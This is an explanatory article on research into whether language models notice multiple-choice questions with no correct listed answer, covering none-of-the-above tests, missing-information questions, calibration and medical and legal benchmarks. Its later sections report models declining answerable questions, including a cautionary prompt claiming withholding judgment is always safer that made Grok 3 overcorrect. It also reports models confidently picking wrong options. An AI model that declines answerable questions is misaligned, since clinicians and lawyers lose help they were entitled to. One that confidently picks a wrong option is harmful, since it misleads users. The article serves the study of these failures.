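# Whether language models can recognize questions that have no correct listed answer

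## What is a question with no correct listed answer?

A multiple-choice question has no correct listed answer when every option is wrong. Examiners try to avoid such questions, but researchers who study language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write them on purpose. They take a question from a medical or legal test, remove the correct option or a fact on which the answer depends, and check whether the model notices. Lists of candidates outside exams can also be incomplete. A doctor's shortlist of diagnoses can lack the disease the patient has, and Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, points out that the court decision a lawyer needs is often missing from the candidates.

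### One question, changed four ways

Take this invented question:

> A hospital ward's protocol sets the dose of a drug at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. A child on the ward weighs 20 kg. What single dose should the child receive?
>
> 200 mg / 250 mg / 300 mg / 400 mg

The question doesn't name the drug, so answering it requires only multiplying 15 by 20 to get 300. This is an intact question, meaning it is unmodified and still lists the correct option. The table shows four ways to change it.

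| Change | Vignette | Options | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the right option with "none of the above" | complete | 200, 250, 400, none of the above | none of the above |
| Delete the right option and allow a blank | complete | 200, 250, 400 | leave it blank |
| Delete the child's weight | weight missing | 200, 250, 300, 400 | point out that the dose depends on the weight, and ask for it |
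| Add "I cannot answer" | complete | 200, 250, 300, 400, I cannot answer | 300 mg |

The top two rows are both answer-removed questions, in which no listed dose is correct. In either case, a model that does the calculation gets 300 mg and finds no matching option. The rows differ in how the model can indicate this. In one, "none of the above" is a listed option that the model can pick like any other. In the other, only the instructions mention that the model may leave the answer blank. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) includes a format similar to the blank version, in which the instructions permit "none" as a reply.

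*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) words the none option as "None of the other answers", which is accurate wherever it appears in the list. If the none option appears only on questions where it is correct, a model that always picks it gets a perfect score. Demir avoids this by adding the option to every question, including those whose correct answer is still listed.

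Deleting the weight produces a missing-information question. The researcher also has to change the answer key, because 300 mg is still on the list and still marked as correct, but a model that picks it has assumed a weight that nobody gave. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar everyday example, in which a dog owner has a prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The researcher also has to remove any details that suggest the missing value. If the vignette had included the child's age, a reader could have estimated the weight, and whether the question was still answerable would have been a matter of judgment.

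The last row is a control. Nothing is missing from the question, so the "I cannot answer" option should make no difference, and a model that chooses it misses the correct answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) combine this control with the missing-fact test by preparing each medical question in four versions: the original, one with an abstention option, one with key facts deleted, and one with both changes. If the model must return one of the listed letters, the version with deleted facts and no abstention option has no right response, but it can still show whether the model becomes less certain.

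Abstention here means declining to give a substantive answer, whether by choosing an option for doing so, leaving the answer blank, or saying so in words.

### Three reasons to decline

In ordinary speech "I don't know" covers several situations that these tests need to keep apart.

The model may not know the answer. Suppose a model that is bad at multiplication is given the intact question. The question is sound and the correct answer, 300 mg, is listed, so the problem is with the model, and a better model or a calculator would fix it.

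A question may have no correct answer among those listed. Suppose the options for a dose are 200, 250 and 400 mg, but the correct dose is 300 mg. A competent model may have learned the correct dose and can use it to rule out all three options. The most helpful reply would be "none of these, it should be 300 mg".

A question may also have no correct listed answer because it leaves out information needed to answer it. For example, if a question asks for a child's dose of a drug prescribed by weight but omits the weight, medical knowledge and arithmetic aren't enough to work out the dose without weighing the child.

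A question is answerable if, as given, it has a correct answer. Answerability depends on the question and is the same for every model taking the test. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines answerability separately from a model's confidence. The survey uses *a(x)* for the degree to which a query *x* can be answered and *c(x, y)* for the model's confidence in a response *y*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If either is zero, the system should decline. (A third term covers queries that a system should decline on ethical grounds.) The dose question without its weight has a very low *a*, even if a model's *c* is high.

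A model can give the same response for different reasons, and observers see only the response. Suppose a model miscalculates and gets 350 mg, which is not among the options. On the intact question, it might choose "none of the above" if that option were available, and be wrong. On the answer-removed question, it would choose "none of the above" for the same bad reason, and be marked right. One correct refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model recognized the problem. Comparing its responses to intact and modified versions of the same question provides better evidence.

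The wording of the abstention option can also blur these states. In one experiment, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaces the correct option of a medical exam question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". If the question about the child's dose were changed this way, it would still give enough information to calculate 300 mg, but that answer would not be listed. A careful model could reasonably reject the abstention option as false and have nothing left to choose. Because the test treats "no listed answer" and "cannot be settled" as the same thing, a failure on it is harder to interpret than a failure on a plain none-of-the-above question.

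Kirichenko and colleagues also distinguish questions that more context would make answerable from questions that have no agreed answer, however much detail one adds. Exam questions with something removed rarely belong to the second kind, because their original versions had an answer key.

### The exams and the models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. Two of them supply much of the raw material.

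Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected the MedQA questions in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* from medical licensing exams and practice tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Of these, 12,723 are in English. Many describe a patient, and the test-taker must choose the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. In one, a 27-year-old man has had painful urination for three days, and his urine contains white blood cells but the culture is negative. The options are the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the autoimmune disease lupus. The correct answer is chlamydia. Each question has four options because Jin and colleagues dropped one wrong option at random from the American and mainland Chinese questions. An answer-removed test drops the correct option instead.

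Removing the correct option does not always leave a question without a correct answer. The man's question is about the *most likely* cause, so without chlamydia, one of the remaining three options is still the most likely of those three. Many exam questions have this comparative form, and deleting the best option can make the second-best one defensible. For this reason, Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check each altered question to confirm that "None of the other answers" had become correct.

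*When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) introduces CaseHOLD, a legal benchmark of about 53,000 questions built from United States court opinions. A holding is the legal rule a court lays down when it applies the law to the facts of a case. Judges who cite an earlier case often add its holding in parentheses. Each CaseHOLD question removes that holding from a passage and lists five options to replace it, which are the one the judge wrote and four similarly worded holdings from other citations. In one question, the passage is about a restaurant's name and consumer confusion. The correct option is about a company that registered a confusingly similar corporate name, while the wrong ones are about matters such as breach of contract. Because the answer key records the holding a particular court gave for the cited case, removing that holding leaves no correct option, even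 though another might support the passage fairly well. In medicine, removing the best answer can make the second-best one correct.

In these tests, an ordinary language model generates text piece by piece, which may be a single letter or a paragraph of advice. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems, such as those in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final answer and reward the model for getting it right.

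A decision model takes in a passage and a question with its options, and returns a probability for each option. It generates no text. TypeSafe AI released the first one, Jev, in September 2026 and called it a "System One model". The programmer Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the plainer term "decision model". TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't" hallucinate (make things up). This is true in the narrow sense that a model without text output can't invent a court case, but it can still give its highest probability to the wrong case in a list. If a question lists only 200, 250 and 400 mg and all three doses are wrong, their probabilities must still add up to 100%. Unless someone adds a none option, the model can indicate a problem only by spreading probability across the options or reporting low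 confidence.

A model's confidence is reliable if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence ("I am 80% sure") or compute it from the model's internal probabilities. A model that is well calibrated on intact questions is not necessarily well calibrated on questions whose correct answer has been removed, because every substantive option is then wrong and any confidence in one is too high.

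When answers are free text, someone also has to decide whether a reply counts as declining. "I can't be certain without her weight, but 300 mg is probably fine" partly declines and partly answers, which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention. With thousands of replies to read, researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that is given the question and the reply and classifies the reply. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, have their judge return "yes" or "no" for abstention. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against Australian clinical policy, instead avoids the need for a judge by requiring answers in a fixed form that includes an explicit way to decline, so a simple program can score them.

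### Two errors that accuracy hides

An intact question can end in a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer-removed question can end only in a wrong pick or an abstention. Two rates follow, which Demir defines in the same way for law:

- The **wrong-pick rate** is the share of answer-removed questions on which the model still picks a substantive option.
- The **false-abstention rate** is the share of intact questions on which the model declines although the correct option is present.

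Papers use different names for a wrong pick. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), for instance, calls it an "inappropriate confident answer". Some papers report abstention recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained. If those cases are just the answer-removed questions, recall is 100% minus the wrong-pick rate. Wen and colleagues also count wrong answers to intact questions as cases where the model should have abstained, so in their version the two figures no longer add up to 100%.

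Accuracy is the number of right answers on intact questions plus the number of correct abstentions on questions whose correct answer was removed, divided by the total number of questions. A wrong pick and a false abstention lower accuracy equally, so the score does not show how many of each a model made.

In an invented example, Model A answers every question and gets 90% of the intact ones right. Model B declines 30% of the intact questions, so it gets only 66% right and the other 4% wrong. But Model B also declines 80% of the answer-removed questions, while Model A declines none.

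| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-pick rate | 100% | 20% |
| False-abstention rate | 0% | 30% |
| Accuracy with 50 intact and 50 answer-removed questions | 45% | 73% |
| Accuracy with 95 intact and 5 answer-removed questions | 85.5% | 66.7% |

On the evenly split test, A gets 45 of the 50 intact questions right and none of the answer-removed ones. B gets 33 of the intact questions and 40 of the answer-removed ones, so it wins by 73 to 45. On the test with only five answer-removed questions, the same A beats the same B by almost 19 points. If *s* is the share of intact questions, A's accuracy is 0.9*s* and B's is 0.66*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*), and the two are equal when *s* is about 0.77. So on a test with 23 answer-removed questions in every hundred, both models score about 69%, even though A never declines to answer. Whoever builds the test chooses that proportion. Demir removed the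 correct holding from 31% of questions. An ordinary exam always includes the correct answer and gives a blank no more credit than a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing.

The two rates do not depend on the mix of questions, but they should be read together because either one is easy to bring to zero. A model that declines every question never makes a wrong pick, and Model A never abstains falsely. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. *AusClinBench* treats confident errors as its main safety measure on the ground that a person can take over after a decline but has no signal to do so after a confident error. Demir reasons similarly about law, where a wrong citation can end up in a court filing and an unnecessary abstention means an extra lookup for the lawyer. For the child on the ward, a decline leads to a call to the pharmacy, while a confident error leads to a dose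 of 400 mg. Still, most wards would be frustrated by a model that, like B, declined three in ten questions that had a correct listed answer and sent them to the pharmacy.

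## What did the first tests on general questions find?

Tests with unanswerable questions are older than chatbots. In 2018, a typical question-answering system took a question and a paragraph and highlighted the words that answered the question. In the standard benchmark, SQuAD, the paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs did not answer, then mixed these with the old questions to make SQuAD 2.0.

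Each new question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A careless reader asked to name the treaty would give the name of the act.

The best system scored 66.3 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and gives full marks for a correct abstention. People scored 89.5, and a system that declined every question would have scored 48.9. When systems or people did answer an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the planted wrong answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried unanswerable questions produced by software, for example by swapping a name or a number. The best scores on these were 15 to 22 points higher, because a missing answer is much easier to notice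 when no wrong answer looks right.

The 2018 systems were specialized programs that learned the task from SQuAD 2.0's own training questions, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The later tests in this section evaluate general-purpose language models, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

### "None of the above" as an option

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", whether or not the original option was correct. If right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, "none of the above" is correct on about a quarter of the questions, and a model that ignored it would lose about a quarter of its right answers.

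The models were Anthropic's, with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most had no chat training. Their accuracy fell sharply. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and its confidence in that option was badly calibrated. Showing it twenty example questions with their answers didn't help.

The same models did much better on a true/false version, in which they saw one proposed answer and judged whether it was correct. The largest model was well calibrated on this version, but overconfident at the extremes. Kadavath and colleagues had suspected such a difference because an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare the options with each other.

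### Picking the least incorrect option

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose that a model answers a multiple-choice question by ranking the options and picking the top one, without deciding that the others are wrong.

Take the dose question again, where the right answer is 300 mg. Suppose two models judge each dose separately and find these chances that it is correct:

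| | 200 mg | 250 mg | 300 mg | 400 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30% | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Model D | 3% | 5% | 90% | 2% |

The rows needn't add up to 100%, because each option is judged separately. Both models pick 300 mg on the intact question, so they get the same mark on an ordinary exam. Without 300 mg, Model D has good grounds to reject every remaining option, while Model C still gives 250 mg a better than even chance of being right. A model that only ranks the options would pick 250 mg in either case, since it comes first in both rows once 300 mg is gone. "None of the above" is also hard to rank, because its truth depends on all the other options.

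To test the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the options in every order. This removed most lucky guesses and any advantage from a tendency to pick a particular letter. They then replaced the right option with "none of the above". GPT-4o, the strongest of their seven models, chose it on about 60% of these questions and chose a wrong option on about 40%. The other six, which included GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and versions of Meta's Llama, chose "none of the above" on 12% to 44%.

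The true/false results support the hypothesis more directly. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right MMLU options but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95% and rejected 73%. Another possible explanation is that these models are biased towards answering "yes". A model with that bias would accept too many wrong options even if it gave the right ones a clearly higher probability. This might also explain why Kadavath and colleagues, who measured calibration, got a more favorable true/false result.

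In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues took questions that the models had got wrong and replaced the option each model had chosen with meaningless text. The models then chose the right answer in 31% to 58% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the right answer had been a close second choice. But a random guess among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time, so the lower results are very weak evidence for this.

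### Large drops in ethics, small ones in mathematics

Tam, Wu and colleagues (*None of the Above, Less of the Right*, 2025) ran a larger test on MMLU with 28 models, including DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

The researchers first tried to remove questions that would still have a reasonable answer without the correct option. For example, one MMLU question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo", the stage just before, becomes a reasonable choice. GPT-4o did most of this sorting. It agreed with human judgment on 72% of a 200-question sample, so some of these questions probably remained.

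Average accuracy was 74% on the original questions and 35% when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on the changed questions, at 66%, down from 91% on the originals. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 93% to 59%, and Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80% to 21%.

When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, average accuracy was 67%. If the models had ignored the new option, the questions should have been slightly easier, because there was one fewer wrong answer to choose from. Accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that the models sometimes chose "none of the above" when the right answer was still listed.

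The drop in accuracy varied widely by subject. When "none of the above" was correct, accuracy fell by 66% in business ethics and 61% in questions on human aging, but by only 20% in high school mathematics and 18% in college mathematics. The paper's abstract gives smaller drops, 48.1% for business ethics and 14.6% for mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it isn't listed, while in business ethics it has to compare the merits of the options. Some of the gap may also come from questions where one of the remaining options is defensible, which happens more often in ethics than in mathematics.

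When GPT-4o mini had to answer immediately, without reasoning, the probability it gave to its chosen option fell by an average of only 3 percentage points once the correct answer was no longer listed.

### How people do

Most studies of how models handle "none of the above" don't test people, but education researchers have studied the option for decades. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. That is a drop of about a third, compared with about half for the 28 models. The comparison is rough because the students and models answered different questions, but people clearly find such questions hard too.

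Some people get such a question right without knowing the answer. A student can correctly choose "none of the above" just by recognizing that the three listed diagnoses are wrong. Education researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rich and Johanson found in 1990 that questions with this option separated strong students from weak ones about as well as questions without it.

Tam and colleagues also point to research on eyewitnesses, who often pick someone from a police lineup when they should pick nobody. As in a multiple-choice test, being asked to choose suggests that one of the options is correct.

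### When the instructions say to choose

A model may also pick a wrong option because it is following instructions. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with two wrong options and no "none of the above". Many were addition problems, such as 59 + 63 with the options 117 and 123, followed by an instruction to respond only with A or B. A model passed if it objected or gave the right sum anyway.

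The researchers tested three versions of the instructions: they warned the model that the answer might not be listed, added nothing, or told it that it must choose exactly one option. They also ran a control with one right and one wrong option. The table gives the percentage of addition problems that some of the models passed.

| Model | Control | Warning | Nothing added | Must choose one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
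| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 0.1 | 0 |
| o1-mini (a reasoning model) | 100 | 39 | 42 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, before chat training | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after chat training | 89 | 53 | 16 | 16 |

Adding a one-sentence warning took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from almost never objecting to almost always objecting. It could evidently tell that both sums were wrong, so its failures without the warning are weak evidence about its arithmetic. The format gave it no permitted way to object, and a user who demands A or B might reasonably expect one of them. In another version, the options were random nouns such as "chair", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one.

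The two Qwen rows suggest that chat training makes models more obedient, but the DeepSeekMath-7B models fit this pattern less well. With nothing added to the prompt, the base model passed 92% of the addition questions, a version trained to follow instructions passed 12%, and a version with further training on human preferences passed 100%. Small changes in wording also changed the scores. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 80% over six phrasings of the A-or-B instruction, compared with 42.5% for the original phrasing.

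Góral and colleagues gave a similar quiz to 50 people, with 27 ordinary additions and three that had no correct option. People typed their replies, so they could object. On average they got 26.5 of the ordinary questions right, but 14 of the 50 caught none of the three trick questions. If, as reported, those 14 caught none and another 15 missed exactly one, the average number caught could be at most 1.86, not the 2.02 given in the paper. Góral and colleagues also report that over 80% of people "struggled", which seems to count everyone except the eight who made no mistake on the whole quiz. Still, if 14 of 50 adults accepted a wrong sum all three times, people show this kind of obedience too.

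### Memory or reasoning?

Models learn from internet text, which may include MMLU and its answers. A model that has memorized a question can pick the familiar answer without understanding the question. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) tested for this by replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers". The model then has no familiar answer to pick and has to rule out the other options.

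The first tests used MMLU and a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public, both in English and Spanish. The models had to reply with only a letter. When "none of the others" was the correct answer, they lost on average 57% of their accuracy on MMLU in English and 50% on the private exam. GPT-3.5 fell from 66% to 9% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests that the model avoided "none of the others", perhaps because it had learned that this option is rarely correct in real exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%. The two reasoning models lost less than other models with similar original scores, with OpenAI's o3-mini falling from 89% to 65% and DeepSeek-R1-70B from 72% to 60%.

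Memorization could explain the larger loss on the public exam, but the two exams also differ in subjects and difficulty. Sánchez Salido and colleagues cite a second sign of memorization, that models lose more in an exam's original language, which they are more likely to have seen. But in their own averages, models lost slightly more on the translated version of both exams (58.4% against 56.9% on MMLU and 50.2% against 49.8% on the private one). A large drop is therefore weak evidence of memorization. Model C in the example above, for instance, would fail in the same way on a question it had never seen.

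### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest from early 2025. The closest results for newer models come from *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, which tested eleven models in September 2026. Unlike the earlier studies, it asked questions about long passages that the models could read. The researchers removed the right answer from two of every five questions and gave every question a "none of these" option.

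Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a wrong-pick rate of 10% and a false-abstention rate of 18%. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rates were 12% and 27%. The eight models with downloadable weights, some of them from 2024 and 2025, had wrong-pick rates between 34% and 56%. All eleven models tested ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they can probably do better.

Listing "none" among the answers still helped. When the researchers offered it only in the instructions, Qwen3-8B's wrong-pick rate rose from 46% to 98%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 10% to 12%.

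A test in the same paper bears on the least-incorrect hypothesis. The researchers combined the options of five questions about one passage into a single list of 20 and asked the model to match each question to its answer. A model that recognizes the right answer should do as well as before, while a model that gets there by eliminating three weak options now has many more to eliminate. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 percentage points of accuracy, and two of the weakest models lost 24. The researchers also tried lists of 20 with each question's three wrong options replaced by right answers from other groups of questions. No model did worse on these than on the ordinary questions, so the length of the list didn't cause the drop. The least-incorrect hypothesis seems to describe weak models better than strong ones.

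Decision models can only choose from the list, so they face the situation that Góral and colleagues created on purpose. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested Jev and two rivals, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with no correct choice. Without a "none" option, the models' average confidence in a wrong choice was between 74% and 87% on two of the three datasets, one about picking software tools and one about cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

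When the list included a "none of the above" option, the models' success depended on the wrong choices, much as it had in SQuAD 2.0. The models chose that option on at least 93% of lists filled with random choices from elsewhere in the dataset. On the human rights cases, they chose it only 7% to 37% of the time when the list held the case's own wrong choices.

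## What happens when the right option is removed from medical exam questions?

People who write medical exams choose wrong options that would tempt a half-prepared student. A medical question with its right answer removed is therefore more like the human rights cases above than like a list of random options. Since 2025, several research groups have removed the right answers from such questions and found that models still pick a wrong option on anywhere from 6% to about 95% of them.

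### An invented organ and two ways to decline

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) built the MetaMedQA benchmark for *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, including noticing what one doesn't know.

MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions in the style of the American licensing exam, each with four substantive options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports that the right answer is a substantive option on 1,096 questions, "None of the above" on 115 and "I don't know" on 162. Of those 162 questions, 100 are about an organ that doesn't exist and the rest are malformed.

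*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes MetaMedQA, scores it by plain accuracy. A model that never declined could get 80% that way, so the benchmark's other scores are more informative:

- **Missing-answer recall** is the share of the 115 questions on which the model chooses "None of the above".
- **Unknown recall** is the share of the 162 questions on which it chooses "I don't know or cannot answer".
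- **Confidence** is a number that the model gives with each answer, which researchers compare with whether the answer was right.

Two later studies that reran the benchmark made this last comparison with two measures. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

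In the table, the GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5 rows come from *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), and the other two rows come from Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho.

| Model | Accuracy | Missing-answer recall | Unknown recall | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% | 0.276 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.062 | 0.819 |
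| Jev (a decision model) | 74.8% | 53.9% | 10.5% | 0.063 | 0.845 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 73.9% | 8.6% | 0.146 | 0.801 |

A model can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. GPT-6 Sol was the best of the four at noticing a missing answer, but it chose "I don't know" on only 14 of the 162 questions that called for it. It therefore gave some other answer to at least 86 of the 100 questions about the invented organ. Jev's confidence separated right from wrong answers best, but Jev chose "I don't know" almost as rarely as GPT-6 Sol.

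The low unknown recall may overstate how often the models invented facts about the organ. Because the organ doesn't exist, every listed claim about it is arguably false. "None of the above" is therefore a reasonable reply, but the answer key marks it wrong. Likewise, a model that says "I don't know" when the right answer is missing has declined to answer, but it gets no credit for missing-answer recall.

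GPT-5.5's much higher unknown recall may be partly due to the format. The study that tested it asked the model to judge, with each answer, whether more information was needed, which could have hinted that a question might be defective. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave GPT-6 Sol one plain message with no examples. They also cite the original study by Griot and colleagues, where GPT-4o's unknown recall was 3.7% with an ordinary prompt and between 44% and 52% with prompts that contained warnings.

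GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors on the whole benchmark. Based on the recall scores above, 178 of them were on the 277 questions with no right substantive option. It was at least 90% confident in 180 of its 237 wrong answers, so it must have been that confident in at least 121 of the 178.

Jev gave that much confidence to only 48 of its 346 errors. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared roughly the most confident half of each model's answers, both models were right about 94% of the time. A clinic that accepted only that half and sent the rest to a doctor might therefore do about equally well with either model. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was too high overall, but the answers it was more confident in were still more likely to be right.

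Results like these fit poorly with the unqualified claim that language models lack metacognition. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) challenges that claim using 45 invented cases that varied the strength of the evidence and left out information. A medical model's confidence fell when information was missing and was higher on right answers than on wrong ones, though not reliably. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* treats recognizing a missing answer, recognizing a question whose answer can't be known, and having well-calibrated confidence as separate abilities, which is also the simplest interpretation of the table.

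### Sixty-eight questions checked by a clinician

Bedi and colleagues replaced the right answer in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and 68 questions remained after a clinician checked them. If the other 32 were dropped because another option had become defensible, removing the right answer fails to produce a usable question about a third of the time.

In March and April 2025, the researchers gave both versions of the 68 questions to six models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. "None of the other answers" is right on every altered question, so a model's wrong-pick rate is the share of those questions it got wrong.

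| Model | Right on originals (of 68) | Right on altered questions (of 68) | Drop in percentage points | Wrong-pick rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 | 16% |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 | 57% |

These counts come from the article's table. The article's text lists the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o under the wrong models. For example, it reports Claude's 26.5-point drop as GPT-4o's.

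The article's confidence intervals also look wrong. With 68 questions, accuracy can change only in steps of 1/68, or about 1.47 percentage points, but the endpoints of all six intervals are multiples of 1/74. For instance, DeepSeek-R1's interval runs from 2.70% to 18.92%, which is 2/74 to 14/74. The researchers may have calculated the intervals on an earlier set of 74 questions. The journal does not appear to have published a correction. The counts are unaffected, but the intervals don't reliably show how uncertain they are. That uncertainty is large because the test has so few questions, and DeepSeek-R1's entire drop in accuracy amounts to six of them.

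Like Sánchez Salido and colleagues, Bedi and colleagues take a drop in accuracy as a sign that a model was matching familiar patterns, since both versions of a question require the same clinical reasoning.

Lack of knowledge can't explain most of the failures. Llama picked a wrong option on 39 altered questions but had missed only 13 of the originals, so it had answered at least 26 of those 39 correctly when the right option was listed. A few of those 26 correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

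But pattern matching is only one explanation for the rest. A model could work out the right treatment, not find it listed, and choose the closest option, as the least-incorrect hypothesis predicts. It could also tend to avoid a none option in general. The design can't distinguish these explanations because the original questions lacked a none option, so they couldn't show whether models would choose it when a correct answer was listed.

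### A mixed exam, with the option to leave a blank

Two of the same researchers addressed this in a larger study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026). The study shuffled intact and answer-removed questions together, so a model had to decide each time whether a correct answer was listed. Clinicians use "premature closure" to mean settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information.

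The study used 500 MedQA questions and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a collection of exam questions from more than 60 medical schools across Africa. The researchers removed the right answer from half the questions in each set without replacing it. They told the model to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. The model filled in a short form with its choice (or "null" to abstain), a code for the reason if it abstained, its confidence, and a rationale of one to three sentences.

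Five models took this exam between November 2025 and April 2026, each under two prompts. The baseline prompt told the model to respond as a careful clinician. The cautionary prompt added that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and ended with "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The table gives the wrong-pick rates.

| Model | MedQA, baseline | MedQA, cautionary | AfriMed-QA, baseline | AfriMed-QA, cautionary |
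|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Average | 71% | 47% | 70% | 48% |

With the baseline prompt, every model picked a wrong option on more than half of the questions whose correct option had been removed, although the instructions allowed it to abstain. It is unclear how many of these picks a doctor would defend, because the paper doesn't describe a clinician's check like the one after which Bedi and colleagues kept 68 of 100 questions.

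Each model's baseline rate differed by at most four points between the two exams. Handler and colleagues chose AfriMed-QA partly because African exam questions, and the diseases and working conditions they describe, are less common in training data. If the models failed on MedQA mainly because they had memorized its answers, they should have done better on the less familiar exam. They didn't, which is some evidence that the tendency to pick a listed answer depends more on the model and its instructions than on the particular questions.

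### What caution cost

The cautionary prompt reduced wrong picks for every model on both exams. Grok 3's rate fell most, by 46 points on MedQA and 39 on AfriMed-QA, which moved it from the middle of the group to the lowest rate. Grok 3 also became less accurate on questions that still listed the right answer. Handler and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, though they show the size of the loss only on a chart.

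With the prompt, the other four models lost an average of 1.0 percentage point of accuracy on intact questions, while GPT-5.4 abstained on more than 20 additional answer-removed questions per hundred and DeepSeek R1 on about 25. If the prompt had only made these models abstain more often at random, their accuracy on intact questions would have fallen by about as much as their abstentions on answer-removed questions rose. The additional abstentions were mostly on answer-removed questions, so the models could detect to some extent that something was wrong with those questions but had answered them anyway without the prompt.

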